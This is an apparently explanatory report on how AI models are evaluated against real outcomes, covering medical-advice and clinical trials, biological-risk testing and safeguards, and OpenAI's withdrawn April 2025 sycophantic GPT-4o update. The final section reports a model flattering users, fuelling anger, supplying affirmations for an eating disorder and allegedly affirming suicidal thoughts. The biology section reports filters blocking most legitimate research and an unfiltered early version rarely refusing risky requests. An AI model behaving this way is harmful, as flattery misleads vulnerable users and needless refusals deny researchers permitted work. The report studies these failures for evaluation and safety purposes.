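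To understand the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never added more. One person given a gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

A single missing detail could change the advice. Two people described to GPT-4o a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. One also said that the headache came on suddenly, and was told to seek emergency care. The other left out that detail, which a doctor would probably have asked about, and was told to lie down in a dark room.

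The number of suggestions helps explain the later loss. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Some people judged the suggestions by their tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

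### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a person, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, so it doesn't test whether a model would get those facts from a patient.

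Simulated patients scored 57.3% on the course of action, almost exactly what the models scored with no patient, even though the simulated patients had to hold a conversation. Their results also varied much less than those of real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line through the scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation matched a 10-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. The margins of error were wide because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the results are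 compatible only with a weak relationship or none.

Other researchers have since found similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same non-medical tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and objected less often when something went wrong. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated patients tended to be polite, structured and medically coherent, and to lack the emotion and odd phrasing of real patients.

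Developers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that draws on patterns in 10,965 real chatbot conversations and controls how much each user reveals in the first message. A proper check of such a simulator would compare its results with people's. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) instead checked whether simulated patients stuck to their medical profiles, and an AI judge rated 96.6% of what they mentioned as accurate. That figure doesn't measure what they left out, and many of Bean's participants, who also had a script, left out important parts of it.

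### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

Much of the newer evidence still comes from testing models alone. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 published cases, adding examination findings and test results step by step. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations a doctor draws up early on. Patients at home are usually at the start of a case, the stage at which the lead researcher, Arya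 Rao, said the models struggle, "when there isn't much information".

A model could make up for some of this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that tests should check whether a model asks key questions before it gives advice. Better questions would help with the information patients leave out, but patients would still have to choose among the model's suggestions.

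How much a model helps also depends on what the user knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a chatbot ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than Bean's participants which details to enter and which answers made sense. The illnesses were also rarer, and nobody in the control group diagnosed one of the cases correctly, so the model could add far more than it would for a common cold.

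Researchers would have to repeat Bean's trial with newer models to find out whether the gap has closed for the public. Such evidence has been scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found that research on symptom chatbots relied mainly on self-reports and ratings of the chatbots' output.

### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

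GPT-4o, which failed to help the British public, did much better at checking clinicians' work. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during each visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read it but may overrule it.

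Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

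Those figures amount to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. They imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%, so most of the errors still occurred with the tool.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they didn't know who had the tool, their disagreement more likely hid part of the effect than created it. Grading by AI models showed a larger effect. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, perhaps because it favoured notes that a related model had influenced.

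The workflow mattered as much as the model. An earlier version of the tool required officers to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. During the new version's first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the system responded too slowly, a problem that had not shown up in tests before launch. They fixed it, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. With the same model, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, against 40% in the group without the tool.

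The need for quick answers also affected the choice of model. OpenAI says its models' performance on HealthBench, its medical benchmark, doubled from GPT-4o to o3. But Penda found that a quick response mattered more than the finer judgement of slower reasoning models, because officers find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have spoken to the patient.

OpenAI paid for the study, co-wrote it and selected the physicians. The physicians rated written records, which is a more basic limitation. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

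### What happened to the patients

A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients much more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

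Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool helped. The adjustment may have reversed the result because some clinics' patients were unevenly divided between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the other. If clinics like that had higher failure rates regardless of the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

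The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With its other assumptions unchanged, detecting a reduction of a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, would take roughly 40,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. According to calculations they cite, detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

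The records again looked better when officers had the tool. The odds that expert reviewers rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate were 1.7 times as high. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Antibiotic use for fever and treatment for high blood pressure did not clearly differ, though these comparisons involved few patients.

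The clinicians also often did not fully use the model's advice, much like the participants in Bean's trial. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 20% fully and another 57% partly. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified. This time the officers had no extra incentives to use the tool.

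Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. If she had sent the baby home and it had stayed well for two weeks, the visit might have counted as a success. This is only one case, and a longer trial could show how often this happens.

### Putting the user into the test

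A test of medical advice for the public should start with what people actually type, let the model ask questions, and score the decision the person makes at the end. It also needs a control group. Without one, Bean's trial would have shown that people using chatbots named a relevant condition a third of the time, but not that they might have done better with a search engine. Trials of novices in a biology laboratory use the same approach to study dangerous skills.

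Such tests can be quick. Bean's participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Analysis, writing and review took up most of the 18 months between the first participant and the journal article. A developer could run a similar trial very cheaply before a release, though doctors would need to write new scenarios once the old ones became public. Developers could also run simulated patients through the same scenarios to find out which results they can reproduce, then use simulated patients to measure those results between trials with people.

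A tool for clinicians needs a trial in a working clinic, because the delays and ignored alerts at Penda appeared only there. Even then, the result depends on the clinic as well as the tool. Penda already audited its care and gave staff regular feedback. A clinic that did less of this might have more errors to prevent but less success getting staff to act on the tool's advice.

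## Biological risk: test scores, a laboratory trial and decisions made without outcomes

Bean and colleagues could count how many people chose the right course of action after consulting a chatbot. Biosecurity specialists worry most that someone will use a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and testers can't measure that outcome in the same way because they can't stage such an attack. A developer that waits for a real attack will be too late to prevent it.

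A developer would learn very little even from a year without a major outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Such an outbreak would almost certainly not happen that year whether the true chance was 0.2% or 0.7%, so its absence would hardly help anyone decide between the two figures.

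### A chain of substitutes

Evaluators therefore infer the risk from things they can measure. They usually start with question sets, which test what a model knows about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. To treat a high score as a sign of danger, they have to assume that the model could pass this knowledge to someone who lacks it, and that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for that person.

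In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or use it to write a plan that other specialists grade. The graders have to judge from the written plan alone whether it would work. Trials with novices at a computer show whether they can get useful answers, but don't test the practical work.

A laboratory trial includes that work, using harmless materials. Using its results to judge real risk still means assuming that people who succeed in a well-stocked laboratory could also succeed with a dangerous organism, in secret, with equipment they had to find themselves. None of these tests measures how many people would want to try.

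The chain is better at ruling out danger than at establishing it, because a high score leaves every later step in doubt. A model that can't answer the questions, even with good elicitation, probably can't guide a novice through the work. METR (2026), in a post by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below, says developers could rely on this argument until models began to outscore experts on most biology benchmarks.

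### High marks in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used question set from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 troubleshooting questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Later models scored between 55% and 61%.

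Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, while newer models scored 55% to 61%. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but it resembles the gap in the medical advice trial, where people did much worse than the models they consulted.

Scores also depend on which questions the tester uses. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 text-only questions in a 279-question version of the test. It describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

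Models did help novices considerably with other work at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. But there was very little evidence from laboratories. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants.

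### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the non-profit Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, and participants in both groups had four hours of training in how to use such models.

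The participants worked on five tasks and could try each as often as they liked. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for making a virus from scratch. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

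| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It represents four people with models and five without.

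### What nine successes can show

The completion rate in the group with models was 0.79 times the rate in the group without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. If 6.6% is the right rate for people without models, the interval for people with models runs from 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of novices would finish without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if models doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

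A much larger trial could settle this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site had.

The trial does rule out what most of the forecasters expected. Parry and colleagues collected predictions before the results were known, and the median prediction was that 27% of the people with models would finish. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and a result as low as the four who did would have been almost impossible by chance. The 95% interval for that group's completion rate is about 1% to 13%, which also excludes the superforecasters' median prediction of 16%.

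The virologists' median was 40%, the furthest from the correct figure. There were only 17 virologists, so they could have ranked last by chance, but the result is a reason for caution about red-teaming, which relies on such experts to judge what a novice could do.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. This gave them more successes to analyze, because many people had succeeded at the easier tasks. They estimate that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, if the statistical model's assumptions are right. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

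The pooled estimate relies on the tasks having enough in common for results on one to be informative about another. It is also weaker evidence than a planned analysis, because the researchers chose it only after seeing how few people had finished. Other results also suggest a benefit, however. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models reached the step. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the trial does not rule out that they gave none.

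### Missing skills or bad advice

How long the finding will last depends partly on why the models helped so little. A better chatbot might not change much if novices mainly lacked practical skill, but the result could go out of date with the next release if the models gave bad advice.

Some evidence suggests that practical skill was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so some may have been asking for help in ineffective ways.

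The evidence for bad advice comes mainly from the DNA task, the only one in which people with models did worse. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on a benchmark about this kind of work, but in the trial the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not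 the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. But the models' mistakes clearly mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger benefit, because they report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. But better advice on past questions doesn't show how many more people would finish, and it can't help with steps where the obstacle was practical skill.

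The participants judged the usefulness of models more accurately than the developers in METR's first trial did. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more confident that a model would have helped. A failed experiment is hard to mistake for a success, so those who used the models got the clear feedback that the developers had lacked.

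### A late result and a missing sequel

Active Site finished collecting data on 22 August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the last week of the trial. By publication, Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The reanalysis of the transcripts took until November 2026, about 15 months after the last session.

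Preparation took even longer than the trial. Four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. METR argues that money isn't the main obstacle, because question sets can cost about as much and become too easy for new models within months. It thinks skilled staff are harder to find, and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each model.

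As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, but Active Site has one in progress or recently finished. MATS's *Active Site*, a research fellowship page, offers fellows data from a "new 2026 novice uplift study". Active Site's *Summer Humanities Fellow* advertised an eight-week job for people with almost no laboratory experience, from 26 June to 21 August, and its *Research Protocol Technician* advertised another from 24 September to 20 November. Both jobs appear to be places in the study, though this isn't explicit in the adverts. If analysis again takes six months, results from the second group would appear in May 2027.

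The forecasters expect little change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with models would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size couldn't distinguish 7% from the first trial's 5.2%, but it could detect a jump to, say, 25%.

### Ratings without outcomes

Developers have had to make decisions in the meantime. In July 2025, while the laboratory trial was still running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer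 rule out that their models could give such help.

Later ratings still depend heavily on question sets. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes tests that include biorisk knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On the biorisk test, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%. Most or all of the 15-point difference therefore comes from fewer refusals rather than greater knowledge.

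To estimate the ability that refusals hide, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised Rosalind's score from just below OpenAI's 80% guideline for a High rating to 85.0%. With refusals counted as correct, Rosalind passed the guideline on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating. OpenAI cautions that these tests don't fully measure a model's ability to cause biological harm.

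Anthropic has a further threshold, CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. In November it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, after teams that included experts used the model to develop plans. According to findings quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days.

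The feasibility scores support Anthropic's verdict, but the participants' time estimates are weaker evidence. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours available. METR's developers had been equally sure that AI saved them time when it had actually slowed them down.

thezvi agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds another complication. By August the company had updated its definition of the threshold, so judgements made at different times may not apply the same standard.

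### What outside testers can check quickly

Evaluators can learn whether a model's safeguards work much faster than they can learn how dangerous the model is. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer safety filters switched off rarely refused a set of requests that earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

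SecureBio could see the fault directly and check the repair by repeating the same requests, but it could not observe whether the repair would prevent an attack. Its biology benchmarks showed no distinct jump in ability, and OpenAI again rated the model High. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that scores on the tests for that rating had fallen slightly.

The results of even a quick check can go out of date or need correction. OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% almost two months after the model's launch, because the tester had let Astra, but not the models it was compared with, search the web. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' refusals after release with 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered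 rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that a system card written at launch could not include.

### Precaution and its critics

The argument for precaution rests on the size of the possible loss. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year in expected losses. Even a one-in-ten chance that models help that much would be worth $400 million a year to eliminate. Nobody can check the opinions behind these figures, and no single developer controls the whole risk, but the figures show why a developer might act before it has proof.

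Safeguards also take months to build, METR notes, so a developer that starts after a trial finds danger will start too late. Using safeguards early also shows which harmless requests they block. A developer that keeps control of the model can tighten or loosen them as evidence arrives. It can't do this with an open-weight model, so the case for caution is stronger for those models.

But precaution also hinders legitimate scientists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. Anthropic says it cut biology blocks by about 40% from the previous version without weakening its safeguards. If so, many of the previous version's blocks did not improve safety.

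A more basic objection is that nobody can show a precautionary rating to be wrong. If no attack occurs, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. The rating means only that the developer can't rule out danger, and a developer can nearly always say that. In the laboratory trial, for example, models helped much less than experts had predicted, but the participants were novices using 2025 models, so a developer could reasonably keep its rating for newer models and more skilled users.

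A developer's judgement that a model is safe is just as hard to test, because almost every year will pass without an attack whether or not the judgement is right. Routine feedback also encourages developers to relax safeguards, because biologists complain when a model refuses to help them, but nobody reports the attacks that safeguards prevent.

The steps that lead to the final rating are easier to test than the rating itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun to compare one substitute with real outcomes. Its model predicts whether each of 21 experiments supported its hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the predictions against unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have seen these results in training, but 21 are too few to measure small improvements.

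Active Site hopes to go further by building a simulated laboratory from the records of real participants. A fellow could test how well the simulation predicts results left out of the data used to build it, and developers could then run it on each new model within days. It would still need a new trial from time to time, because simulated patients had failed to predict how real people would use medical advice.

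A developer could also make its rating testable by stating, before the next trial's results come out, what completion rate would lead it to raise or lower that rating. METR recommends deciding in advance which results should trigger stronger safeguards. If a developer also committed in advance to which results would trigger weaker safeguards, critics of precaution could hold it to that commitment.

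## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: quick user feedback that misled its developer

Chatbot users can rate any answer with a click, so developers get plenty of feedback on everyday conversation, whereas they get almost none on whether their precautions against biological attacks work, because such attacks are so rare. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and to decide whether to release it. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release.

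The fault was sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. Flattery is the mildest form of sycophancy, and OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

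### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training and the release decision in detail. The software developer Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

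OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

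An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user:

| Answer | Score from the other signals | Share of users who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 60% |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 80% |

If w is the weight on approval,

reward = (1 − w) × score from the other signals + w × share who approve

With a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours the honest answer. They score the same at a weight of one third. Suppose that three changes each raise the weight by seven percentage points. Any one of them raises it to 27%, where the honest answer still scores higher, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. All three together raise it to 41%, where the flattering answer scores 0.74 and the honest one 0.72.

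The ratings in this example are sincere, but people give them when they read the answer, before they have acted on it, so they can't take into account whether the business later failed. The signal is often useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that everything went right.

### The checks that the update passed

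Before a release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests that could block the launch, but these mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user. Sycophancy may harm the person asking for help, even if that person has no malicious intent.

Results on the fixed tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update.

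The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. In the invented example, it would show approval rising from 60% to 80%, which looks like a great success. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion. To catch the fault, OpenAI needed to measure something it hadn't trained the model to increase, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later.

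OpenAI's expert testers talked to each new model, an exercise the company informally called a "vibe check", and a few reported that this one felt slightly off. But they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to imitate the user. None of this had yet led to a test in the release process.

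OpenAI had good scores and satisfied users, but a few testers felt uneasy about the update. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. To judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time, we would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI's accounts don't include that figure. If testers had doubts about most updates, OpenAI could have learned little from their doubts about this one. A specific test for sycophancy would have been more useful than giving the testers' impressions more weight, because it could have produced a number to compare with the previous version's.

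### Five days from release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored early usage and user feedback, while people complained about the flattery. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

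This feedback came much faster than in most of the earlier cases, where it took many months. It was faster partly because anyone could recognise the fault by reading a few answers. OpenAI could also undo the release, because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version.

Users of the full release could complain in their own words and compare answers, which is probably why it revealed what the A/B test had missed. A user who sees one flattering reply may enjoy it. The praise loses its value when thousands of people find that ChatGPT has called each of their ideas brilliant, but individual ratings don't show this.

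Even so, five days is a long time at ChatGPT's scale. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used it each week.

### Harm that takes months to appear

Some people may have acted on bad advice or become more attached to a mistaken belief without complaining. Evidence on such harm arrives much later and rarely concerns one update.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued OpenAI. According to Techzine, they allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a suicide note. OpenAI acknowledged the seriousness of the case and said that GPT-5 was better at handling crises. Raine died two weeks before the update, so the allegations concern the earlier version of GPT-4o, whose behaviour OpenAI had considered acceptable.

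The first figures on how many users might be at risk came in October, six months after the update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two groups contain about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

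Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because of it, so the figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The figures are also hard to measure, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose seven of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of such users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will flag about six of the seven and ten other people. The measured rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

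A change over time is even harder to detect. Suppose a faulty version increased the number of users with signs of suicidal planning by 1%. That would be 12,000 more people a week, but the measured rate would only rise from 0.15% to 0.1515%. It would rise by the same amount if the detector's false-alarm rate went up by 15 in a million.

A lawsuit gives much more detail about one person, including what the model wrote. It can't show what that person would have done without the model, or how often similar conversations ended well. Lawsuits are also a highly selected sample, since families sue after a tragedy.

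Randomly assigning users to model versions could separate the model's effect from the user's condition, and developers already do this in A/B tests. But to study harm that develops slowly, OpenAI would have to keep people on the same version for months, and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. It would also have to track what happened to people outside the chat. If one version began to look dangerous, the company would find it hard to justify keeping people on it to finish the study.

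### What OpenAI changed, and whether the fault declined

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds to block a launch. It committed to treating them this way even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It also planned an extra trial stage for volunteers and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

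OpenAI took longer to respond to the slower harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 it began to route some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

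The October figures also allow a comparison between tests and use. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, from August and October, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. It also estimated how much the rate of unsatisfactory answers fell in production traffic:

| Area | Unsatisfactory answers in the test, old and new version | Fall in the test | Fall in production traffic |
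|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

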